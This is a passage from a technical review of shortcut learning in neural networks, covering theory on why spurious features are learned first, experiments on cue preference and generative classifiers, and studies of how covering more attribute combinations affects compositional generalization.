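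Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive similar rates for neural networks. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats the training of a very wide network as a linear problem, and assume that separate parts of the network handle the core and spurious features. The core and spurious parts of the output then start to grow at rates β_c/2 and β_s(2α − 1)/2, so the spurious part grows faster at first when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. These rates resemble the gradients above but describe the output, because Fazla and Hashemi define a feature's strength by its effect on the output. Their strengths correspond to the squares of those in the linear model, and the factor of one half comes from a different error measure.

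They prove that when the condition holds, the expected error on the minority groups rises at first while the error on the majority groups falls. If strengths vary between examples, a network may learn some minority examples early and push others further towards the wrong answer. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for the bird and the background separately, using images of landbirds on land. The output for the background alone converged much faster than the output for the bird alone.

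In the linear model, any early lead for the shortcut is temporary. The error is lowest at w_c = 1/β_c and w_s = 0 for any α below 1, whatever the strengths, so gradient descent eventually reaches the intended rule. This takes longer when there are fewer exceptions. As the spurious part of the output approaches the right answer on the majority, the remaining error comes increasingly from the few images where colour predicts the wrong label. With β_s = 2, β_c = 1 and a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.01, the model starts to classify the minority groups correctly after about 295 steps at 95% agreement and about 1,470 steps at 99%.

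When colour matches shape in 100% of the training examples, the model never reaches the intended rule of classifying by shape alone. Training stops once the contributions from shape and colour add up to the label, with 0.2 from shape and 0.8 from colour. The model has learned something about shape, but colour has a larger effect on its output. On a blue square the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model answers "circle".

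### When the intended rule is harder to compute

In this model, shape and colour differ only in strength, and a single weight is enough to use either. In photographs, the core feature usually takes more computation than the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where the intended rule requires a combination of inputs and the shortcut requires only one input.

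Each example is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂,

which is 1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the "exclusive or" function, XOR. Neither number predicts the label alone, because x₁ agrees with it exactly half the time. The third number, x₃, agrees with the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples, so λ is the share of the minority groups. The other d − 3 numbers are random noise. A rule that reads off x₃ is linear, whereas the intended rule must multiply two inputs.

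The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative sum with zero (ReLU) and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The network's output is the average over all neurons. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Every batch is new, so this setup does not reproduce the memorising that large networks do on Waterbirds.

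LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases and track the size of two parts of each neuron's weights. The spurious weight is the one on x₃, and the signal component is the part of the weights on x₁ and x₂ that helps with XOR.

1. Phase Ia is very short. Some neurons start with a spurious weight whose sign conflicts with that of their outgoing weight. Training flips the spurious weight, so that every neuron pushes the output towards x₃.
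2. In Phase Ib the spurious weights grow exponentially. The signal components can grow by a similar factor per step, but they start with far less to build on. Because x₃ alone predicts the label, every neuron gets a steady push on its third weight. A neuron gets a useful push on its first two weights only as far as it already responds to the right combination of them, and for small random weights that is very little. The constant part of the push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on nearly all examples is simply x₃.
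3. Phase II takes up most of training. The network is now increasingly confident, correctly on the majority and wrongly on the minority. Confident correct answers add little to the gradient, so the spurious weights grow more slowly, and the growth of the signal components becomes exponentially small.

The slowdown comes from the logistic loss, the standard error measure in classification. It weights each example by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin, or how far the output lies on the correct side. At the start, m = 0 and the weight is 0.5. At m = 3 the weight is 0.047, so the example contributes less than a tenth of what it did at the start. Minority examples keep a large weight because the network gets them wrong, but if there are few enough of them, their total contribution remains small.

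The theorem concerns a network trained for about as long as XOR would need on its own. Margalit Glasgow had shown that without a spurious feature, a network of this kind learns XOR from a number of examples proportional to d times a power of log d. With the spurious feature present, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after a comparable number of steps, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C),

accuracy on the majority groups ≥ 1 − d^(−C) and accuracy on the minority groups ≤ d^(−C),

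where C is a large constant. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. The sample size matches the one for XOR alone up to a very slowly growing factor. If the network starts from much smaller weights, the proof needs larger batches, so the network fails even with more data than XOR alone would require.

The proof assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share must shrink to zero as the inputs get longer. Waterbirds, with its fixed 5% of mismatched birds, doesn't meet this condition. The theorem better fits data sets whose minority cells are almost empty. But only Phase II depends on the assumption, so the shortcut's early lead in Phase I also holds for a constant minority share.

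When the minority makes up a constant share λ of the training data, the majority's push on the spurious weights weakens as its margins grow, but the opposing pull from the misclassified minority does not. The two balance at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 2.9 for a 5% minority. Beyond that point, the spurious weights shrink and the signal components can start to grow substantially. For a single idealised neuron whose signal starts at 0.01, LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula implies that the signal overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of time with a 5% minority and 59 with a 1% minority.

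They support this with simulations on inputs of 100 numbers. In a run with a 10% minority, the spurious feature dominated and the signal stayed suppressed, as in the phases above. With larger minorities, several neurons picked up the XOR signal around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. It still kept the shortcut, with some neurons specialising in XOR and others in x₃. More neurons specialised in XOR when the minority was larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary because they have no proof for a whole network with a constant minority share.

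The split between neurons would explain why retraining only the final classifier, as DFR does, works so well on Waterbirds. Some neurons already compute the core feature, and the retrained classifier can give them more weight. Another method, Just Train Twice, trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. It relies on those being mostly minority examples. In the XOR model, this requires training the first network at least until the end of Phase I, because its errors may not follow the shortcut before then.

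### Which cue wins when several work equally well?

In the XOR model, it is clear by design which feature is simpler, but with images it isn't obvious whether a network will find shape simpler than size, or age simpler than gender. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured directly which features networks prefer by making several features perfect predictors of the same label.

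Their main images come from DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added colours. They chose three values each of colour, scale, shape and orientation, and gave each of the three classes its own value of each feature. Every image in class 1 might be a small red square at one angle, and every image in class 2 a larger green ellipse at another. The training set therefore contains only 3 of the 81 possible combinations. When a test image has the colour of class 3, the shape of class 2 and the size of class 1, the class the network predicts shows which feature it uses.

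Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, each ten times from different starting weights: a plain feedforward network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All of them relied mainly on colour. Across all combinations of features, their answers matched the colour label close to 100% of the time. For every other feature, the feedforward network and the transformer matched the label 33.3% of the time, as expected of a model that uses only colour. The ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the class, the networks relied mainly on scale.

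On face photographs from the UTKFace dataset, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, but no single attribute dominated. The three together did not fully explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those they were trained on. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the photographs contained another, unlabelled cue.

They explain the ranking by complexity, which they estimate as the size of the smallest ResNet that can learn a feature with less than 1% training error. Colour took 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Earlier theoretical work had argued that if one sets a network's weights at random, the probability p of obtaining a particular function f has an upper bound that falls exponentially with its complexity K:

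p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. If simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights, training is more likely to end at one of them. To test this, Scimeca and colleagues first trained networks on balanced data to use a particular feature. They then disturbed the weights and retrained the networks on the data where all features agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to colour even after large disturbances. Those that had used shape, scale or orientation drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew.

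The consistency across architectures is good evidence that the preference depends on the features and not on one network's design. The complexity explanation is weaker because its measure of complexity is how large a ResNet must be to learn a feature. That is close to measuring how easily ResNets learn the feature, and ResNets are among the networks whose preference the explanation should account for. The ranking from the disturbance test also differs slightly, with shape ahead of scale.

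### How predictive a cue is, and how easy it is to extract

A model can learn to rely on one feature even when another predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that most earlier experiments had mixed together. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

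In one experiment, each input was a list of 100 numbers generated from two hidden features. The core feature alone predicted the label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was never more predictive than that, but it was made more available by multiplying its contribution to the input, in some cases by 64. Each network trained on 3,200 examples, and the results are averages over ten runs.

If two features carry partly independent information about the label, even an ideal classifier uses both. So Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They defined shortcut bias as how much more the network relies on the shortcut than the optimal classifier does, on a scale from −1 to 1. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied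 more on the more available feature even if it was less predictive. In Hermann and colleagues' illustrated example, the bias was 0.53.

The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks, which only add and multiply by constants, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons was enough to produce a clear bias. Hermann and colleagues proved a version of this result for very wide networks with two layers. By their measure of sensitivity, linear networks have no bias towards more available features, while ReLU networks are always biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features.

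This fits the linear model above, where strength determined which feature the model used first but did not determine its final solution as long as there were exceptions. The theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size, because it relies on several approximations and the two features first differ in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

Hermann and colleagues also varied availability in images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each object carried one of the features. The larger object was more available because it covered more pixels, as the background usually does in a photograph. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger object, and at a size ratio of 4 it did so even when that object was the worse predictor.

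In one experiment, ResNet-18 networks were trained on images drawn from Waterbirds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, while the background's predictiveness varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds fell much more steeply than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or taking the colour out of the background raised accuracy again without changing any correlation. So a network can rely less on the background even when the mutual information between background and label stays the same.

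Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) later tested a related question with different experiments and more kinds of network in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a faint texture over each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and varied how often the texture matched the class. A match rate of 10% makes the texture uninformative. They then tested the networks on images whose texture belonged to the wrong class.

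One version of the experiment used seven fixed ways of representing an image, six of them from existing networks, and trained only a final classifier on top. The other version trained two smaller networks in full. The table shows how often the answer followed the object and how often it followed the texture.

| Texture matches class in training | Final classifier only: object | Final classifier only: texture | Whole network: object | Whole network: texture |
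|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

At a match rate of 75%, the object identifies the class in every training image, while the texture is wrong in a quarter of them. Networks trained as a whole still followed the texture on three out of four test images. This is a strong case of availability outweighing predictivity, but the networks were also poor at recognising objects, with only 30.5% correct even when the texture was useless. The fixed representations contained more information about objects, and classifiers built on them used the texture much less when it was wrong in some training images, though they also followed it when it was always right.

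The preference for texture appears in more than one network design. In a separate task with four shapes and four textures, a small convolutional network chose the texture on 87.9% of images where shape and texture conflicted, and a small vision transformer did so on 93.7%. The preference also returned quickly when Park and colleagues continued training the networks that had learned from uninformative textures, this time on data with a strong texture shortcut. One pass through the new data raised texture choice from 6.8% to 82.7%, and after 48 passes it was 100%.

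### Does the preference come from the training objective?

All the networks above are discriminative classifiers, which learn to predict the label from the input, p(y | x). Once the background gives the right label for most images, training does little to make a discriminative network use the bird. A generative classifier instead learns what inputs look like given the label, p(x | y). To classify an image, it computes how probable the image would be under each label, multiplies by how common the label is, and picks the label with the highest result. Because it has to model the whole image, it must keep learning after it has modelled the background.

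If the preference for shortcuts lay entirely in the data, switching to a generative classifier should make no difference. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this prediction on five benchmarks. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to an image. The classifier adds noise to the test image, has the model remove it once for each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model that reads the label before the text, and chose the label that made the text most probable.

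Li and colleagues compared these with ordinary discriminative training and with methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts, including Just Train Twice and a version of DFR that balances only the classes. No method received information about which feature was spurious, and they chose the settings by accuracy on the training distribution. In the table, "under shift" means worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, where it means accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital. FMoW contains satellite images, and CivilComments contains online comments to classify by toxicity.

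| Benchmark | Ordinary training, in distribution | Generative, in distribution | Ordinary training, under shift | Best discriminative method, under shift | Generative, under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
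| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best under distribution shift on all five benchmarks. It beat the best alternative by more than 46 points on Waterbirds but by only half a point on CelebA. On CelebA and CivilComments it was less accurate on the training distribution, by almost 11 points on CivilComments.

The models in the image comparison differ in more than their objective. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a different architecture, while the smallest ResNet has 26 million. Li and colleagues tried larger ResNets, which did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion model also works on images compressed by a network that was trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple statistical compression fitted to each benchmark, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 79.4% to 61.7%. That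 is still almost twice the score of ordinary training, but a good part of the advantage depended on the original compression network. On Camelyon, the simpler compression did better, at 93.8%.

CivilComments allows a cleaner test, because the same language model can train on either objective. The model is a discriminative classifier when the label comes after the text and a generative one when the label comes before it. With the same architecture and size, the discriminative version scored 91.4% in distribution and 35.7% on the worst group, while the generative version scored 79.8% and 61.4%. A third version, which first learned to model the text without the label and then learned to predict the label, scored 35.4% on the worst group. The generative version's gain on the worst group therefore came from learning how the text depends on the label, not just from modeling the text.

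This shows that the objective affects how much a model relies on a shortcut, at least on one data set. But it overstates the practical gain, because a discriminative model with a more suitable design reached 53.3% in the worst group, and 58.1% with balanced classes.

Li and colleagues also measured gradient sizes during training on CivilComments. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, while the gradient from minority examples started high and then decayed. The majority gradient vanishes in the same way in Phase II of the XOR model, when examples the model already classifies correctly and confidently stop contributing to the gradient. In the generative model, the majority and minority gradients were similar throughout training and rose slightly.

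Generative training favours features that vary little within each class, which helps only if the core feature is one of them. Li and colleagues tested this in a simple numerical example with one core feature, one spurious feature that is right 90% of the time and many noise features. When the core feature varied little within each class, it separated the two classes perfectly, and linear discriminant analysis, a standard generative method, gave the spurious feature almost no weight. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, gave the spurious feature considerable weight and used the noise to fit the examples where that feature was wrong. When the spread of the core feature was increased from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution. Logistic regression also did better on both counts when the noise was weak, because there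 was less for it to overfit.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. For benchmarks with two classes, the diffusion classifier tries 100 noise samples with each label, so classifying one image takes 200 passes through a large network. Li and colleagues call this much computation impractical at present.

The generative objective also doesn't determine how a model will classify combinations of features that are missing from the training data. If every training square is red and every circle is blue, colour is as consistent within each class as shape, so learning what squares look like doesn't make shape the more reliable sign. A blue square is then improbable as a square because of its colour and improbable as a circle because of its shape. The model's classification depends on which mismatch it penalises more, and colour may well count for more than outline because it covers the whole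 object.

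## Does covering more attribute combinations remove the shortcut?

Covering more attribute combinations usually makes a model rely less on shortcuts. In controlled image experiments, it helps far more than adding images of combinations the data already contain. It is less clear how many combinations a data set needs. In some experiments, networks did well on unseen combinations only when training covered more than three quarters of all possible combinations, while in others a quarter was sometimes enough.

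In an early study, *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks to recognise both an object's category and the viewpoint from which it is seen. They kept the number of training images constant, varied how many category-viewpoint pairings those images covered, and tested all networks on the same held-out pairings. Networks trained on more pairings did significantly better on the held-out ones but worse on the pairings they had trained on, so an i.i.d. test would have favoured the less varied data. One likely reason for the worse performance on trained pairings is that each had fewer images. Another is that a category reveals less about the viewpoint when it appears with more viewpoints, so the networks lose a clue that helps on an i.i.d. test.

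### The (n,k) grid

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe experiments of this kind with two numbers. Two attributes have n values each, which gives a grid of n × n cells. In training, each value occurs with k values of the other attribute. The training set then fills nk cells and leaves n(n − k) empty for the test, so combination coverage is k/n. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, the grid looks like this:

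| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Training | Training | Test | Test |
| Blue | Test | Training | Training | Test |
| Green | Test | Test | Training | Training |
| Yellow | Training | Test | Test | Training |

The network has to name both the colour and the shape, so neither attribute is spurious for the task as a whole. But each is a spurious feature for predicting the other. Every colour and every shape appears in training, but some combinations, such as a red triangle, do not.

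With n = 2 and k = 1, this is the table of red squares and blue circles with two empty cells. Raising k makes colour less informative about shape. If every filled cell holds the same number of images, the mutual information between the attributes is log₂(n/k) bits.

| k (for n = 4) | Filled cells | Coverage | Mutual information | Best training accuracy on shape from colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
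| 1 | 4 | 25% | 2 bits | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% | 1 bit | 50% |
| 3 | 12 | 75% | 0.42 bits | 33% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 0 bits | 25% |

From k = 2 onwards, a rule that uses only colour no longer fits the training data, but a partial shortcut still does. In the grid above, red occurs only with squares and circles, so a model can use colour to rule out triangles and stars, and use the outline only to choose between the two remaining shapes. This rule is right on every training image but wrong about the shape in every empty cell. For example, it labels a red triangle "square" or "circle".

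A rule of this kind fits the training data as long as any cell is empty, because the data don't determine the answer for empty cells. The rule becomes less useful as coverage increases. At k = 2, colour rules out two of the four shapes, and at k = 3 it rules out only one. Whether coverage removes the shortcut therefore depends on when a network stops using such exclusions, which needs to be tested experimentally.

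### How accuracy changes with coverage

Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on several sets of simple images, such as handwritten digits in different colours and rendered objects of different sizes and hues. They began with n = 3 and k = 2, where training covers six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had trained on. On the unseen ones, accuracy fell by only 3% to 17% for at least one attribute in each data set, but by 27% to 95% for others.

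Some of these drops are too large to be explained by random guessing. Digit recognition fell by about 78%, to roughly 22% correct, while guessing among three digits would give 33%. A network that used colour to rule out digits would score below chance like this. The uneven drops also fit the networks' preference for easily extracted features, since a network that recognises colour reliably can use it to narrow down the digit.

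Uselis and colleagues then tested whether more images could make up for the missing combinations. With n = 3 and k = 1, they increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images on two data sets, and up to 120,000 on two others. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. This result is weak evidence about the value of more data, because at k = 1 the two attributes are fully confounded, and extra images of the same combinations cannot change that.

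Uselis and colleagues ran a better test on MPI3D, a collection of photographs of simple objects. They repeated the comparison at k = 2, where the attributes no longer determine each other, and again found no benefit from extra images of the same combinations. This result doesn't show whether much larger increases in the number of images would change the networks' behaviour.

Increasing coverage did help. Uselis and colleagues set n to its maximum for each data set, raised k, and measured three things. The first was accuracy on unseen combinations. The second was *decoded accuracy*, which shows whether the network's internal representation contains the attributes at all. They measured it by training new linear classifiers on the representation, using images from every cell, including those the network wasn't trained on. The third was how closely the representation follows a simple additive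 structure, explained below.

| Coverage | Decoded accuracy | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Additive structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Chance | Absent |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | Starting to appear |
| Above 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most data sets | Strong |

The phase boundaries are approximate. In their summary, Uselis and colleagues put the start of the middle phase at 10% instead of 25%. In that phase, the representation contains both attributes, but a classifier trained on the attribute combinations in the data set makes errors on the missing ones. Retraining the final classifier would fix this, as DFR does on Waterbirds, but only with images of the missing combinations.

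The accuracies are also averages over the two attributes, so 60% could reflect moderate performance on both, or near-perfect colour recognition with only 20% on shape. High coverage was not always enough. On a set of irregular shapes, a ResNet-50 trained on 13 of the 14 possible combinations per value scored 80.1% on the remaining combinations.

Uselis and colleagues also gave the networks an advantage by testing each one after every pass through the training data and keeping the version with the best accuracy on the test combinations. This makes the failures at low coverage more convincing, since even the best version failed. But a developer who has no images of those combinations cannot choose a model this way, so the coverage needed in practice could be higher than the table suggests.

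Accuracy on unseen combinations also rose when n increased and k stayed the same, which complicates the use of coverage as the measure. Going from n = 4 to n = 8 at k = 2 halves coverage from 50% to 25% and raises the mutual information from 1 bit to 2, so the data become more biased by both measures. Accuracy may rise because more values make it harder for a network to learn a separate answer for each combination, while the intended rule becomes only slightly harder to learn.

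### Why two combinations per value can be enough

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation, before the final classifier gives an answer. The representation is *linearly factored* if it is a sum of one vector for each attribute value:

u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square).

Blue squares then differ from red squares in the same way that blue circles differ from red circles. This makes it possible to calculate where an unseen combination will lie. The grid above has no red triangles in training, but it has red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, and

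u(red, circle) − u(blue, circle) + u(blue, triangle) = u(red) + u(triangle).

The vectors for circle and blue cancel, leaving the representation of a red triangle. The same calculation fills the other empty cells. For a red star, it starts from red squares, subtracts yellow squares and adds yellow stars.

At k = 1, the training set might contain only red squares, blue circles, green triangles and yellow stars. No two of these combinations share a colour or shape, so comparing them can't cancel out the contribution of either, and there is no way to tell how much of u(red, square) is due to red. At k = 2, each colour appears with two shapes, and the combinations in the training set form a chain that connects every colour with every shape.

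Uselis and colleagues prove the general result for any n. With k = 2, the 2n filled cells give 2n equations in 2n unknown vectors. The proof treats these equations as independent, although one follows from the rest. This doesn't affect the result, because the only ambiguity left is a shift that adds some vector to every colour and subtracts it from every shape, which cancels in every sum. The proof also requires the vectors to span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that a linear classifier can separate colour from shape. Under these conditions, two combinations per value are enough to construct a classifier that is right in all n(n − 2) empty cells.

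In the experiments, networks needed coverage above 75% to exceed 90% accuracy on most data sets. This is compatible with the proof, which assumes a representation that is already linearly factored, whereas a network trained from scratch has to learn one. One of the data sets, PUG, shows 60 animals in front of 60 backgrounds. Two combinations per value would be 120 of the 3,600 possible combinations, or 3.3%, while 75% coverage would be 2,700. Those 120 are enough to use linear factoring that already exists, but in the experiments the factoring became strong only at around 75% coverage.

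Uselis and colleagues measured how well sums of attribute vectors explain the variation in the representation (R², where 1 is a perfect fit) and how close the colour vectors are to perpendicular to the shape vectors (cosine similarity, where 0 is perpendicular). Above 75% coverage, R² exceeded 0.8 and the average cosine similarity was below 0.1. Both measures improved as accuracy on unseen combinations rose. This fits the theory but does not prove that the structure improved accuracy, since higher coverage could have produced both the structure and the accuracy gain.

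Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) make a stronger claim in a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They argue that, under standard training, a model can generalise to unseen combinations only if its representation has this additive form, with different attributes at right angles to each other. They find this structure partly present in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and models with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

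### Models that have already trained on other data

If models need so many combinations because they have to learn the structure, a model that has already learned it from other data should need fewer. Uselis and colleagues tested this in the 2025 paper with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP, and two versions of DINO, a family of models that learn from images without labels. They kept each model's representation fixed.

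The first test used two combinations per value to calculate the attribute vectors, then classified images of unseen combinations by comparing them with these vectors. No model reached the perfect accuracy that a perfectly factored representation would have given, but on every data set the best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2, the newer DINO model, did best on shape, size and orientation. The models' representations are therefore partly factored, to a degree that depends on the attribute.

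The second test used a small classifier trained on the fixed representation, and varied the coverage of its training data. The table shows the results on the set of irregular shapes for classifiers with two hidden layers.

| Representation | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage | 93% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
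| Large transformer, DINOv2 | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Large transformer, CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Across the data sets, all the pretrained models did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they still needed broad coverage to do well. The comparison may overstate their advantage, because the "unseen" combinations were missing only from the small classifier's training data, and CLIP or DINO may have been pretrained on some of them. With a linear classifier, DINOv2 reached only 86% at the highest coverage instead of 95%, so some of the information about new combinations was not encoded linearly.

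Training on web data does not guarantee high coverage either. Uselis and colleagues counted which nouns and adjectives occur together in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, and found that most possible pairs were missing. For example, "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never appear. The counts probably understate how many combinations the images cover, because people often leave obvious attributes out of captions. Some of the missing pairs also describe things that hardly exist, such as a liquid bed. But the number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of attributes that even a collection this large must miss most of them.

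### Image generators

The experiments so far asked models to recognise attributes. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead trained diffusion models from scratch to draw simple objects from a list of attribute values. They then asked for combinations that were missing from the training data, although every individual value occurred somewhere in it, as in the (n,k) grid. They used fixed rules to check whether each drawing had the right shape, colour, size and so on.

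Their main experiment varied coverage and the amount of data independently. With four shapes and eight colours, they trained models on 25%, 50% or 75% of the 32 combinations, using 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total. For each total number of images, accuracy on unseen combinations rose with coverage, even though each combination had fewer images. Adding images at the same coverage did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images and 75% coverage, the models drew every unseen combination correctly. This is stronger evidence than the fourfold increase at k = 1, because it varies the number of images at several levels of coverage.

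Sethi and colleagues then varied the number of shapes and colours, using about 15,000 images each time. A drawing counted as correct only if both its shape and its colour were right.

| Shapes | Colours | Coverage | Colours per shape (average) | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 25% | 2 | 38.4% |
| 8 | 8 | 25% | 2 | 42.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 100% |
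| 4 | 8 | 50% | 4 | 89.6% |
| 8 | 8 | 50% | 4 | 100% |
| 4 or 8 | 8 or 16 | 50% or 75% | 6 to 12 | 100% in all six settings |

At 25% coverage, accuracy ranged from 38.4% to 100%, so there is no single share of cells that a data set must fill. The number of colours per shape predicted accuracy better than coverage did, and six colours per shape were enough in every case. But the total number of filled cells predicted accuracy almost as well, and twelve settings are too few to tell the two apart. Some results also varied widely between training runs. The 38.4% in the first row has a standard deviation as large as the mean itself, and the 100% in the fourth row comes from a single run.

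The number of shapes per colour also appears to matter. The first and third rows have exactly as many training combinations as colours. Since every colour has to appear, each one occurs with only one shape, as at k = 1 in the grid. A model can then draw the right shape in training by following the requested colour and ignoring the requested shape. This could explain why the third row is so much lower than the other rows with four colours per shape, where each colour occurs with at least two shapes on average.

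If the number of combinations per value is what matters, sufficient coverage takes far fewer combinations. In a 60-by-60 grid, six combinations per value would be 360 cells, while 75% coverage would be 2,700. Uselis and colleagues' finding that more values help even when the number of combinations per value stays the same also suggests this. But the figure of six comes from one pair of attributes that are easy to draw, and other pairs needed more.

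Sethi and colleagues tested eight pairs of attributes. For position and size, size accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 46.3% at 25% coverage to 99.7% at 75%. For position and shape, shape accuracy rose from 12.9% to 100%. Size and shape were harder, and size accuracy reached only 72.3%. These comparisons used the same number of images for each combination, so the total amount of data grew with coverage. They therefore isolate the effect of coverage less well than the experiment with fixed budgets.

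Covering more combinations did not help with shape and number of objects, the one exception. At 75% coverage, the models drew the right shape in 10.0% of cases and the right number in 46.4%, no better than at 25%. These two attributes interfere with each other on the canvas. In most of the drawings, objects touched and merged into one, which the scoring counts as a wrong shape.

Covering more combinations of familiar values also did not help with values outside the training range, which are an example of diversity shift. In the models trained on position and size at 75% coverage, accuracy fell to 21.8% for sizes beyond the range and to 3.7% for positions beyond it. In a model trained on four attributes, an unfamiliar position also lowered accuracy on familiar shapes from 100% to 32.0%, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%.

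### Where architecture changes the answer

Uselis and colleagues used one network with a separate final classifier for each attribute because they expected shared features to help. But Madan and colleagues had found that although sharing a network between category and viewpoint helped on familiar pairings, separate networks did significantly better on unseen ones.

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, confirmed this on a larger scale. They trained more than 5,000 models of many designs on six image data sets. They kept coverage fixed, with the same number of training images and combinations, and varied how similar the test combinations were to the training ones. Their measure, c, is the smallest number of attributes that a test image is allowed to share with its closest training image.

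Suppose a model has to name an object's size, colour and shape, and the test shows a small blue cube. At c = 2, training has no small blue cubes but includes every pair of these values, perhaps in small red cubes, large blue cubes and small blue balls. At c = 1, some pairs are missing too, so there may have been no small cubes of any colour. A model that treats "small cube" as a single thing can pass the c = 2 test but not the harder c = 1 test. With only two attributes, as in the (n,k) grid, every test on an empty cell is a c = 1 test.

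Accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the data sets, most models were close to perfect on new combinations when c was above 1, but did poorly at c = 1. Two data sets with the same coverage can therefore produce very different results, depending on which cells are empty. Success on new combinations also means little without information about how far those combinations are from the training data.

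Using a separate network for each attribute improved accuracy by 21.4% on average over ConvNeXt, the best of the ordinary designs, but required up to seven times as many parameters as a single network. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore proposed a smaller design, the *Attribute Invariant Network*, in which each attribute has its own first layer and final classifier, and all attributes share the layers in between. The image passes through the shared layers once for each attribute. The table compares the three designs, all based on the small network ResNet-18, on four of the data sets. An image counts as correct only if the network gets every attribute right.

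| Data set | One shared network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Across all six data sets, the new design scored 23.4 points higher than the shared network, with at most 16% more parameters. Camposampiero and colleagues chose their models by accuracy on familiar combinations, as a developer would have to, so these gains do not rely on access to the test data. Training for up to 240 times as many steps made no comparable difference.

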